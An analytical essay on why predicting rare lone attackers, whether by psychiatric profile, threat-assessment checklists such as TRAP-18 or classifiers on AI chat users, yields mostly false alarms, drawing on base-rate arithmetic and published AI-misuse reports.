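Researchers long neglected to find out how common the supposed warning signs are among people who never attack. Clemmow and colleagues tried to do this with a survey. They started from more than 200 variables that researchers had used to describe 125 people who carried out or planned lone attacks in the United States, Europe or Australia between 1990 and 2015. They turned most of the variables that did not refer directly to terrorist offences into questions, which they put to 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and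 Western Europe. They recruited these people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

People might not admit to violent wishes or an interest in extremism, so Clemmow and colleagues also tried an indirect method. One random group saw lists of innocuous statements and reported only how many applied to them. Another saw the same lists with a sensitive statement added to each. The difference between the groups' averages should have shown the share of people the sensitive statement applied to, but the method failed because 17 of the 25 estimates were below zero, which is impossible for a share. The estimate for contact with extremists online, for example, was −40%. Clemmow and colleagues therefore relied on a third group of 706 people, who had answered the sensitive questions directly.

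Compared with the public, more of the attackers had a diagnosed mental disorder, criminal convictions, time in prison, a history of substance abuse or military experience. They were more often unemployed, thrill-seeking and low in self-control. In the period before the attack, they had more often lost a job, dropped out of education, gone through a crisis, experienced prejudice or injustice, or become increasingly angry.

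Other supposed risk factors were more common in the public than among attackers. Survey respondents were more likely to have been bullied as children or to have lived with chronic stress. They were also more likely, over the past year, to have lost a relative, had money or relationship problems, been assaulted, or felt disrespected, ignored or helpless. A classifier that treated these experiences as warning signs would rate ordinary people as riskier than attackers. Factors that might protect people from violence, such as having children or a university education, were also more common in the public.

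Alarming conduct was also surprisingly common. The table applies the survey's percentages to the 100 million users, and its last column gives the likelihood ratio each sign would have if every attacker showed it.

| Conduct that people reported | Share of the public | Among 100 million users | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 19.6% | 19.6 million | 5 |
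| Expressed a desire to hurt others | 12.8% | 12.8 million | 8 |
| Interacted with extremists online | 10.9% | 10.9 million | 9 |
| Searched online for extremist material | 7.1% | 7.1 million | 14 |
| Had access to a stockpile of weapons | 3.3% | 3.3 million | 30 |

Someone who once said in anger that they wanted to hit their brother would presumably count as having expressed a desire to hurt others. Behaviour defined this loosely is hardly more useful than a diagnosis for identifying attackers.

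The study has serious limits. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and 55% of them were women, while 98% of the attackers were men, so some of the differences between the groups may be due to sex. The volunteers also described their own lives, while researchers pieced together the attackers' lives from court papers and news reports, and generally counted anything those sources left out as absent. Journalists have little reason to report everyday troubles such as a friend breaking a promise to the attacker. Clemmow and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why the volunteers appeared to have more of these troubles than the attackers.

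These problems matter less for the percentages in the table, which come from the public alone. People may have hidden some of their conduct, and if so, the true figures are higher and the signs even weaker. The survey's 26.2% for diagnosed mental disorder is also close to the 25% that larger surveys find, which suggests the volunteers weren't very unusual.

### The likelihood ratio wall

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, states the arithmetic as a theorem about risk tools in American courts. Judges use these tools on more than a million defendants a year to help decide whom to hold before trial. Let π be the base rate and α the share of flags that ought to be right. The likelihood ratio (LR) must then satisfy

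LR ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π

To prove the bound, we write s for the sensitivity and q for the false positive rate. Correct flags make up a share sπ of the population, and false alarms make up q(1 − π). The odds that a flag is right are the ratio of these shares, which equals the likelihood ratio s/q times π/(1 − π). For at least a share α of flags to be right, those odds must be at least α/(1 − α), and rearranging gives the bound.

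For half of all flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must be 9 at a base rate of 10%, about 32 at 3%, and 99 at 1%. It must be 999 when one user in 1,000 is a real case, and 999,999 when one in a million is. Between 2% and 5% of released defendants are typically arrested for a violent felony before trial, and Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6.

Pollanen's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool, in Broward County, Florida. It labelled 39.6% of the defendants who later reoffended violently as high risk, and 9.2% of those who didn't, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The base rate of violent reoffending was 17.3%, under a broad definition of violence, and 47% of the high-risk labels were correct. Pollanen projects that at a base rate of 3%, only 12% of high-risk labels would be correct.

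The theorem assumes only a yes-or-no flag and a known base rate. It is Bayes' rule rearranged, as Pollanen acknowledges, so it holds whenever those assumptions do. But the claim that no tool meets the theorem's accuracy threshold is empirical and could be wrong.

One weakness of this argument is that a tool's likelihood ratio isn't fixed. Raising the score at which a tool flags people usually raises the ratio, but the tool then misses more real cases. A court tool might therefore reach the required ratio by flagging only a handful of people, although Pollanen replies that it would then miss most violent offenders. The projection for COMPAS also assumes that its ratio of 4.3 would hold for a rarer and more narrowly defined crime. That is uncertain, since likelihood ratios can change with the base rate (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021, *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*).

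Pollanen's base rates come from defendants whom judges released, and the defendants they held may have been more dangerous. He answers that even if the base rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the required ratio would still be about 16, well above what the tools achieve.

Some suicide models have much higher ratios. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists one American model, from a 2023 study led by Coley, with a likelihood ratio of 853.5. That is almost as high as the ratio of the far better test imagined above, but only 13.9% of the model's flags were right. The ratio is also an outlier, since three other models that predicted suicide within 90 days from similar American records had ratios of 7, 11 and 13. Better evidence could in principle overcome this limit, so "wall" is too strong a word for it. But that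 would take a ratio near one million, more than a thousand times the highest in the 2025 paper's list.

The 50% target is also a choice. Pollanen takes it from the legal standard of "more likely than not", but a company that only wanted a person to read the flagged accounts could accept a much lower target. If one correct flag in 100 were enough, the company would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to find attackers as rare as one in a million.

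Pollanen also proves that recalibrating a tool, which means rescaling its scores to match observed frequencies, can't overcome this limit. Rescaling keeps people in the same order, so the same people end up above the corresponding cut-off. It does make the scores reflect actual risk more accurately. A reviewer who sees "1 in 1,100" is less likely to overreact than one who sees "high risk".

### How a good accuracy score can hide useless flags

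Researchers often rate a risk tool by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen harmless person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, reports AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. The measure is popular because it does not depend on the cut-off for "high risk".

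The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate either, which makes it misleading. The far better test has an AUC of about 0.95, which most people would call excellent. The AUC is the same whether the test is used to find attackers, where one flag in 1,100 is correct, or fraudsters, where nearly half are.

Suicide research shows this problem in real data. Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies of machine-learning models, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. The average AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the outcome and the type of study, but the likelihood ratios were only between 6.5 and 9.9. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so even with a ratio of 10, only about one in 1,000 people flagged would die by suicide that year. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are not accurate enough for screening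 or for deciding who gets intensive help.

Some studies' results looked better than they were because of how researchers chose their samples. One model for children in emergency departments had a likelihood ratio of 10.4, and 90% of the children it flagged had harmed themselves. But so had 47% of all the children in the sample. In a population where 2% had, a model with the same likelihood ratio would be right in about 17% of the cases it flagged.

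An AI company could easily make the same mistake. The natural way to test a classifier is to mix a few hundred accounts the company banned for planning violence with a few hundred ordinary ones. Most of the classifier's flags might be right in that test, but nearly all could be wrong when it runs on every user.

### Why adding more traits helps less than it seems

Combining many weak traits can provide strong evidence. If the traits are independent, meaning that having one makes a person no more likely to have another, their likelihood ratios multiply. For example, if ten independent traits are each present in 40% of attackers and 25% of other people, someone with all ten has a combined likelihood ratio of about 110.

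However, almost no attacker would have all ten traits. Among the 100 million users, about 95 harmless people would have all ten, and there is only a 1% chance that any of the 100 attackers would. Flagging everyone with at least seven of the traits would catch about five attackers but also flag about 350,000 harmless people, and the likelihood ratio would drop to about 16.

Unemployment, substance abuse, time in prison and low self-control tend to occur in the same people, so once one is known, the next adds less information. If two traits each had a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and always occurred together, the ratio for the pair would also be 1.6, not the 2.56 given by multiplying them as if they were independent.

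Counting how many traits a person has can fail to distinguish attackers from the public. Clemmow and colleagues added up the less sensitive items on their list about a person's background and predispositions. Attackers averaged 5.7 and members of the public averaged 5.6. For the less sensitive stressful events, the public averaged 5.3 and attackers 3.2. Attackers scored clearly higher than the public only on the sensitive items, such as violence, weapons and contact with extremism.

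Pollanen calls a further problem with counts the surveillance ceiling. He imagines two groups in which 3% of people offend, but the police watch one group more closely. Harmless people in that group pick up more entries on their records, so 35% of them show each of ten risk markers, compared with 15% of harmless people in the other group. If the markers are moderately correlated, 64% of the people flagged by a scoring rule in the less watched group are offenders, but only 11% of those flagged by the same rule in the more watched group are. These are invented numbers in a simplified model, but the direction of the effect seems sound. Something similar could happen with chat logs, since users who confide in a chatbot every night leave far more signs of distress than users who only ask it for recipes.

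Because attackers are rare, a system also has few examples to learn from. Fanshawe and Fazel call this problem and the low share of correct flags a "double whammy". A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten real cases for each trait in a model. By that rule, the 125 attackers in the Base Rate Study would support about 12 traits, but researchers had coded more than 200. A model with too many traits and too few cases overfits, which means it learns coincidences in those cases. If several of the known attackers happened to be left-handed, for example, it might start to flag left-handed people.

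Suicide is far more common than lone attacks, but even suicide researchers often have too few cases. Fanshawe and Fazel cite a study that examined 2,978 risk factors with only 222 cases. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models. Sample sizes were too small in 77% of the analyses, and 63% of the models did not deal adequately with overfitting. Researchers had tested only 14 of the models on new data. More elaborate methods don't reliably solve the problem. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* found that extra detail from health records did not improve the prediction of suicide.

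### What a weak predictor can still do

Some researchers think critics of risk prediction make too much of false alarms. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that nobody can call a positive predictive value too low without knowing what happens to the people flagged. They cite an economic analysis of American primary care, in which a programme of safety planning and follow-up phone calls would be worth its cost even if only 0.07% of the flagged patients would otherwise have died by suicide. Seyedsalehi and colleagues also identified five models that performed well on new data.

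A model can identify a high-risk group even when most of the people it flags are false positives. Spittal and colleagues cite a study of mental-health patients in which the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days. If a clinic can call only 5% of its patients, calling those with the highest scores is much better than choosing at random. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* raises the question of whether clinicians' judgements are any more accurate than the model's, since a clinic that drops the model will have to rely on them.

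This defence works for suicide because the person flagged is also the person who gets help, and an unneeded phone call does little harm. It is much weaker when a flag leads to a ban or a report to the police. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* similarly rejects using such models to justify involuntary psychiatric holds but allows that they could guide low-risk help.

A weak trait might also help when combined with strong evidence. Suppose a user has threatened a named person and asked how to get past the guards at that person's office. If this conduct had a likelihood ratio of 100,000, it would raise the odds that the user is a future attacker from one in a million to about 1 to 10, a 9% chance. If a diagnosis still had a likelihood ratio of 1.6 among people who behave like this, it would raise the chance to 14%, which might affect whose account a reviewer reads first.

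That assumption may not hold, because the 1.6 figure comes from comparing attackers with the general public. The relevant comparison is with people who make such threats and never act on them. Mental illness may be as common among those people as among attackers, or more common. A diagnosis would then not help predict who will attack, or would even indicate a lower risk.

Using the diagnosis would also lower the scores of people who don't have one. On the same figures, 60% of attackers and 75% of other people have no diagnosis, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and would lower the user's chance from 9% to about 7%. A classifier that raised the scores of users with a diagnosis in this way would therefore lower the scores of most attackers.

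## Does watching behaviour work better than profiling?

Threat assessment is the practice of judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence. Police officers, psychologists and security staff do it to protect politicians, schools and workplaces, usually after someone has reported a worry. They start with one person, whereas a company that scans its users has millions to check. Since the 1990s, assessors have largely stopped looking for a type of person and focused on what people do. They had good reasons to change, but the evidence that behaviour predicts attacks is weaker than some of them suggest.

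### How the Secret Service gave up profiles

From 1992 to 1997, US Secret Service researchers studied all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent American, or approached one intending to attack, between 1949 and 1996. They wanted to know whether assassins shared traits that would help agents recognise the next one. The agency's *Preventing Assassination* (1997) reports that no accurate descriptive or psychological profile of an assassin exists.

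Fein and Vossekuil reported in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (2000), a guide for police, that the 83 people were between 16 and 73 and that almost half had been to college. Few had been arrested for a violent crime. About two-thirds seemed socially isolated and many had a history of serious depression, but the same is true of millions of people who never attack anyone.

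The attackers had more in common in how they prepared. They developed the idea over weeks, months or even years. Most took several practical steps, such as choosing a target, finding out where that person would be, getting a weapon and studying the security. Many considered more than one target, because their aim was often fame, revenge or an end to their own pain. One would-be attacker said he would have voted for the man he was accused of trying to kill.

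None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand. Yet two-thirds of the whole group had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack. Some told relatives, friends or colleagues, but others wrote only in a diary, so other people could have reported fewer than two-thirds of the group.

The Secret Service also studied attacks on schools. Its first study, published in 2002 with the Department of Education, covered 37 incidents and found no useful profile. *7 takeaways from U.S. Secret Service report on targeted school violence* (Randall, 2019) reports that a second study, of 41 attacks between 2008 and 2017, also found no useful profile, although the attacks shared some patterns.

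Looking for several profiles instead of one has not solved the problem. Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, used a computer to group 68 American lone-actor terrorists and 115 mass murderers by background into three clusters, which they labelled criminal, stable and unstable. In the criminal cluster, 41% had a mental illness, compared with 33% in the stable cluster and 67% in the unstable one. Nearly half of the terrorists fell into the stable cluster, where serious criminal records were rare and nobody had suffered chronic stress.

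Attackers' behaviour also varied. The same analysis produced six patterns of preparation and separated attackers who leaked a lot about their plans from those who leaked little. Looking for one typical sequence of behaviour will therefore miss some attackers, as will looking for one typical personality.

### What active shooters did beforehand

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) is the FBI's main study of conduct before attacks. An active shooter is someone who opens fire on people in a public place. The researchers started with 160 American incidents between 2000 and 2013 and kept the 63 for which police files had enough information about the shooter's life. The files included interviews with relatives, school records and the shooters' own writings, so they were a better source than press reports.

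| What the files showed | Shooters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked an intent to commit violence | 35 of 63 | 56% |
| Threatened or confronted the target in advance | 22 of the 40 who had a target | 55% |
| Planned for a week or more | 26 of the 34 whose timing was known | about three-quarters |
| Had a diagnosed mental illness | 16 of 63 | 25% |
| Had suicidal thoughts or behaviour at some point | 30 of 63 | 48% |

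The researchers left out shootings that grew from a sudden fight, so planning is more common in this sample than among all active shooters. The 25% for diagnoses is a minimum, because the researchers couldn't tell from the files whether another 23 shooters had one. Among the 40 whose history was clear, 40% had a diagnosis. Only three of the 63 had a known psychotic disorder, but 39 appeared to be struggling with symptoms such as depression, anxiety or paranoia in the year before the attack.

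Threats against the target were more common among these shooters than among the assassins in the Secret Service's study. This is probably partly because assassins mostly went after famous strangers, while most of the shooters attacked a place they knew, such as a workplace or school. The FBI also counted intimidating confrontations as threats, and nearly all the threats in its sample were made face to face.

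On average, each shooter had shown 4.7 kinds of behaviour that worried someone else. In 41% of cases, somebody reported such behaviour to the police, but Silver and colleagues found no bystander who had reported leakage. In more than half of the cases, someone noticed and did nothing. People noticed the behaviour through what the shooter said in 95% of cases and through something online in only 16%. These attacks happened before chatbots existed, and the online share may well be higher now.

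Ideology was the main grievance of only two of the 63, so few of them would count as lone-actor attackers in terrorism research. The findings may still apply to such attackers, because one of the field's main conclusions, according to Gill, is that lone-actor terrorists look and behave much like mass murderers. Gill also concludes that their attacks are rarely sudden, though he adds that this may be changing.

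### Eight warning behaviours

A warning behaviour is an observable change in conduct that suggests a rising risk of a planned attack. Assessors often use a list of eight developed by the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and his colleagues.

*Pathway* behaviour means researching, planning, preparing or starting an attack. In 1988 an anonymous letter writer told a presidential candidate that he had been at a rally with a gun, within shooting range, and enclosed photographs apparently taken from less than 100 feet away. An *energy burst* is a sharp rise in activity connected with the target, such as driving past a courthouse every day instead of once a month. *Novel aggression* is a first act of violence, unrelated to the target, by which a person tests whether he is capable of violence, such as attacking a stranger.

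*Fixation* is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, which often harms work and friendships. Fein and Vossekuil describe a tenant who had covered her walls with posters of a film actor. *Identification* means seeing oneself as a soldier for a cause or modelling oneself on a warrior or an earlier attacker. One of the shooters the FBI studied had talked of becoming a sniper like a character in *The Turner Diaries*, a novel popular with white supremacists. *Last resort* is the belief that violence is the only option left and that time is short. A father who has lost his final custody appeal might write that he has until Friday to put things right.

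*Leakage* includes vague remarks as well as explicit plans. Another shooter the FBI studied had talked to a petrol station clerk about killing "a family". A *directly communicated threat* is made to the target or the police. The 1988 letter contained one, since its writer promised to shoot next time.

One remark can fit several of these categories. The tenant with the posters told a neighbour that she and the actor would both be dead in a week. The remark was leakage, and it also added a deadline to what had looked like an ordinary obsession. In Justice Trends' *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence*, Meloy describes an analysis of 125 lone-actor terrorists in which fixation typically came before identification.

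### How assessors use TRAP-18

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is a checklist for people who might carry out a terrorist attack alone. It combines the eight warning behaviours with ten longer-standing characteristics:

- a personal grievance joined to moral outrage
- an ideology that justifies violence
- failure to join an extremist group
- dependence on an online community
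- thwarted career ambitions
- changes in thinking and emotion
- failure to form a lasting sexual relationship
- mental disorder
- creativity in planning
- a history of criminal violence

Traits therefore still have a place in threat assessment. The assessor marks each of the 18 items as present, absent or, if there is too little information, unknown. As a general rule, one warning behaviour is enough for a team to manage the case actively, while longer-standing characteristics alone call for monitoring. For example, a team might only monitor a man with a grievance, an extremist ideology and a diagnosis of depression. If he then bought a rifle and visited a mosque he had been cursing online, the team would manage his case actively because those acts are pathway behaviour, a warning behaviour.

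TRAP-18 is an example of structured professional judgement. Every assessor considers the same list of factors, which helps prevent them from skipping a question, such as whether the person has weapons, because the person seems pleasant. The assessor then decides how much each factor matters in this case and reaches an overall judgement, such as low, moderate or high risk. The checklist has no official total score that determines this judgement. An actuarial tool, by contrast, uses a fixed formula to turn the answers into a score, as an insurer does when it prices a policy.

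Many researchers favour structured judgement for extremist violence because there are too few attackers to calculate reliable weights. It also lets an assessor respond to one decisive fact, which a total score might dilute. But two assessors can reach different conclusions from the same facts.

### How well TRAP-18 has done in tests

*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests of TRAP-18 and similar tools for the Campbell Collaboration. It covers 20 studies up to the end of 2021, 13 of them on TRAP-18, with 1,106 participants in all.

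Researchers use statistics such as kappa to measure how well assessors agree. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Three studies of TRAP-18 reported high agreement, between 0.76 and 0.95 on kappa or a similar measure. But the assessors in all three were researchers coding cases for a study, and assessing cases in practice may be harder. With ERG22+, another structured tool, experienced researchers reached 0.93, but 33 trained practitioners who assessed two cases reached only 0.47 on one and 0.59 on the other.

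Missing information is a further problem. Brugh and colleagues tried to apply TRAP-18 to 77 Islamist extremists using public sources, and on average they could not score half of the items. Warning behaviours, which are the more urgent signs, were harder to score than the longer-standing characteristics. An extremist's own writing can fill some of the gaps. In 30 manifestos by lone actors who planned or committed attacks, Kupper and Meloy found an average of 4.5 of the eight warning behaviours. But a manifesto's author is trying to explain an attack, unlike most people who write angrily.

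Four studies checked whether people who committed extremist violence had more TRAP-18 items than people who did not. The results below are correlations between the number of items and violence.

| Study | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Böckler and colleagues | 80 | 0.64 |
| Challacombe and Lucas | 58 | 0.65 |
| Fernández García-Andrade and colleagues | 44 | 0.82 |
| Goodwill and Meloy | 56 | 0.21 |

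The combined correlation was 0.62, which looks almost too good because established tools for predicting ordinary violence or reoffending reach roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues suspect that the small samples or the way researchers chose them may have inflated it. Hindsight may also have inflated it, since an assessor who knows that a man bombed a building may read his old remarks differently. The highest correlation depends on just two violent people among the 44, both of whom scored higher than everyone else.

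The non-attackers were already radicalised or otherwise at risk. That makes them a sensible comparison for police who must choose among known extremists, but the studies can't show how often TRAP-18 would flag an ordinary member of the public. None of the four studies reported how many harmless people it would flag, even among known extremists.

Two other comparisons gave mixed results. Meloy and Gill compared terrorists who completed their attacks with those who were thwarted. Five items differed between the groups, but two of the five were more common among the thwarted terrorists. This comparison is a poor test because the thwarted terrorists also meant to attack, and may have been stopped only because of better police work. Meloy and colleagues later compared attackers with non-attackers and found that seven items were more common among the attackers and two among the non-attackers.

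All of these tests used people whose actions were already known. No study in the review scored people first and then waited to see who attacked, and Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues found that later papers did not fill this gap. The ability to tell known attackers from non-attackers is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that TRAP-18 can "provide accurate estimates of risk", as Meloy said in an interview with Justice Trends. Meloy also co-wrote most of the validation studies and may receive royalties from the tool, although the review does not suggest any misconduct.

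Another weakness of the validation studies is that they counted how many items each person had, a total that assessors are not supposed to rely on. Nobody tested the final judgements of low, moderate or high risk that structured professional judgement produces. Expert weighing could therefore give better or worse results than a simple count.

### Most people who cause alarm never attack

Fein and Vossekuil write that officials and private security staff in the United States deal with thousands of people a year who show an unusual interest in a public figure. Their study found 74 attacks and near-attacks in 48 years, or about three every two years. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, that is about 1,300 such people for each attack or near-attack. The true ratio is uncertain, partly because intervention may have stopped some of them from attacking. A team that prevents an attack can rarely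 prove it, and may record the person as a false alarm.

Leakage would be a weak sign on its own if defined as loosely as in the FBI's study, which included hints and boasts. About one in eight volunteers in the public survey described earlier had expressed a desire to hurt others. If the two figures are comparable, the FBI's 56% gives leakage a likelihood ratio of about 4. This is higher than the 1.6 for a diagnosis but far too low to find one attacker in a million users.

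The case for watching behaviour rests on more specific conduct, such as leaking an intent to harm a particular target, which 16 of the 63 shooters (about 25%) had done. Suppose one harmless person in 100,000 would type such a thing in earnest. Among 100 million users, 100 of them future attackers, a flag for this statement would catch 25 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people. That is 40 harmless people per attacker, compared with 625,000 for the diagnosis flag. The rate among harmless people is a guess, but even if it were ten times higher, the behavioural flag would catch 400 harmless people per attacker and still be far more accurate than the diagnosis flag. At either rate, it would miss three-quarters of the attackers.

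Watching behaviour should work better than profiling because investigators can look for parts of the attack itself. An attacker must have a target and some means of harming it, but need not be ill.

The steps can be hard to see. In the FBI's sample, 35% of the shooters already owned a gun and apparently had not bought it for the attack. Only 14% visited or watched the target beforehand, and 10% researched the site. These figures are probably low because 73% already had a connection with the place, and someone who works at a site, for example, can learn its layout without a special visit. Silver and colleagues warn against using their list of behaviours as a checklist or treating it as predictive, because they had no comparison group for most of it.

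### What mental illness can tell an assessor

A diagnosis does little to identify who might become violent, but assessors ask about mental health once someone's conduct has raised concern. They want to understand what the person believes, why those beliefs involve a particular target, and what might make violence less likely.

Delusions are the clearest example. Almost half of the 83 people in the Secret Service's study had a history of delusional ideas, but few of those ideas led directly to an attack or near-attack. In the exceptions, the content of the delusion mattered a great deal. Some people believed that killing the target would save the world, and some heard voices ordering them to attack a national leader. Such a delusion gives a person both a motive and a target, which are two of the things an assessor most needs to know.

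If the tenant with the posters believed that the actor was her husband and that death would reunite them, her remark about dying within a week would be more alarming. The assessor would want to know at once that the actor was due to appear in her city early the following week. If she held the same belief but had neither made the remark nor approached the actor, the belief would be a reason to offer her care, but there would be much less reason to fear for him.

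The available evidence is not enough to estimate how much such a delusion adds. Fein and Vossekuil did not measure how often people who never attack have delusions about a public figure, so their study gives no likelihood ratio. The cases of the French teenagers whose preaching faded with treatment don't give one either.

Among the FBI's 63 shooters, 21 (33%) had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour within a year of the attack. A national survey that Silver and colleagues cite found that 4% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 8, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from very different sources. The real ratio may be higher, since the files were inconclusive for 28 shooters. This suggests that a recent crisis is more informative than a diagnosis from any point in someone's life. Even so, flagging every suicidal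 user among 100 million would pick out about four million harmless people to find 33 attackers.

Personality may also be useful. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and colleagues in which psychological and personality factors explained radical attitudes and violence better than socio-demographic characteristics did. That supports asking about such factors in an assessment, although a factor that explains differences between groups can still be a poor predictor of what one person will do.

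Fein and Vossekuil, like Corner and Gill, found that mentally ill attackers could usually still plan, so an assessor shouldn't dismiss someone as too disturbed to act.

Information about illness is often most useful for deciding what to do next. Fein and Vossekuil advise investigators to look at the person's family, work and contact with mental-health services when managing a case. If a man has threatened his former boss, managing the case may mean getting him psychiatric treatment, asking a relative to take his gun away, helping him with his debts, or having police protect the boss. Silver and colleagues likewise describe suicidal thoughts as a chance to intervene, and urge people who notice them to get the person help.

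## Do people who misuse AI resemble lone attackers?

Most of the misusers AI companies publicly describe don't resemble lone attackers. They tend to work in groups, for money or for a government. But companies can only describe the people they catch, and their reports on fraud and espionage leave out many of the individuals who might most resemble lone attackers.

### Who gets caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed recent record. It covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (secretly training a rival model on Claude's answers). The users included suspected state espionage groups, extortion gangs, spyware vendors, propaganda outlets and some individuals with a political cause.

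The fraud cases look like businesses. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters run by Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to make the video calls that Claude couldn't, and the feed had about one real person for every three AI characters.

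OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Its members also used ChatGPT for office work, including records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI couldn't determine any one person's circumstances, but some of the people typing the scam messages may have been trafficking victims forced to do it.

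Many of the state-linked users seem to have been doing their jobs. A cyber police unit in a Chinese city used Claude to produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Two members of a Chinese hacking group were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a job at a security company.

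The closest match to a lone attacker in Anthropic's record is a French-speaking hacker who worked alone for a political cause in the spring of 2026. The hacker attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. Anthropic describes the methods at length but not the hacker's state of mind, and the campaign involved no physical violence.

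Some of the people Anthropic banned may not have meant harm. Its five biology cases involve working scientists, one of whom was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research could help people spot a dangerous strain early or create one. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and does not claim they had bad intentions. It banned their accounts partly because they had got around its rules on which countries may use Claude.

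### What gave them away

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information.

| Operation | Who ran it | A clue that investigators used |
|---|---|---|
| Romance and investment scams from Cambodia | A criminal network | A lead from WhatsApp |
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking coordinator | A tip from outside investigators |
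| A grant application for risky virus research | A customer of a platform that resold access to AI models | A classifier blocked the request, and the work was to take place at a military institute |
| About 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency | The sites shared the same hosting |
| Emails to American officials | Operators probably in mainland China | They wrote prompts in mainland Chinese script and kept Chinese office hours |

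OpenAI found scam workers in Cambodia who revealed their work while asking ChatGPT for ordinary help, such as tax advice for someone whose occupation was "scammer". OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes another user who registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets.

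These clues concern what people asked for, how their accounts were connected and who they worked for, not diagnoses or personality scores. Psychological traits might also have been useful, but the investigators don't seem to have looked for them.

### Who is missing from the record

Anthropic says that it chose its cases because they were notable or new, and that they are not typical of misuse. A company also catches careless people more easily than careful ones. In biology, for example, Anthropic treats an openly stated wish to cause harm as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated, since a more capable user would hide it.

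Investigators can also trace a group more easily than an individual. Shared servers, payment methods or instructions can lead them from one banned account to dozens of others. Someone who plans one crime using a single account in their own name has no other accounts for these links to reveal.

The biggest gap is that Anthropic's seven areas include neither sexual abuse imagery nor threats of violence by individuals. OpenAI reports cases of both to the authorities, so we know they occur. We therefore can't use reports about spies and fraud rings to estimate what share of all misusers act alone, or how many of those are mentally ill. The reports do show that much serious misuse comes from organised groups, which the research on lone attackers was never meant to cover.

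### What 832 banned accounts reveal about skill

Anthropic has published one analysis that tests whether a characteristic of users is associated with the danger they pose. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each user's actions using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

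Security analysts often judge attackers by their technical skill. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score and compared skill with the remaining score. The correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation for the number of techniques a user tried was similar, at 0.27.

A correlation of 0.28 between skill and risk is weak. If both follow a bell curve, only about a fifth of the most skilled tenth of users would also be among the riskiest tenth, compared with a tenth by chance. In a sample of this size, investigators who looked only at the 83 most skilled users would find about 17 of the 83 riskiest and miss the other 66.

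Users' requests were more informative. The 54 users who used AI for "lateral movement" (spreading from one hacked computer to others on the same network) had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone. Part of that difference may come from how the score is calculated, because it also reflects how much harm the user's activity could do. Even with a gap of about ten points, the two groups' scores overlap a lot.

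A more basic limit is that every account in the analysis belonged to someone Anthropic had already banned, so it can help to rank known offenders but can't show how to tell them from ordinary users. Guru and colleagues also didn't measure psychological traits. The closest thing in their data is skill, which may become even less useful. Anthropic reports that AI now lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a team of specialists, so it's no longer possible to tell much about attackers from how sophisticated their attacks are.

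### Could personality predict everyday misuse?

Personality seems more likely to matter when people misuse AI on their own initiative. Psychologists call narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness and poor self-control) the "dark triad". A callous student may well be more willing than a kind one to make a fake nude of a classmate or to use a chatbot to harass an ex-girlfriend.

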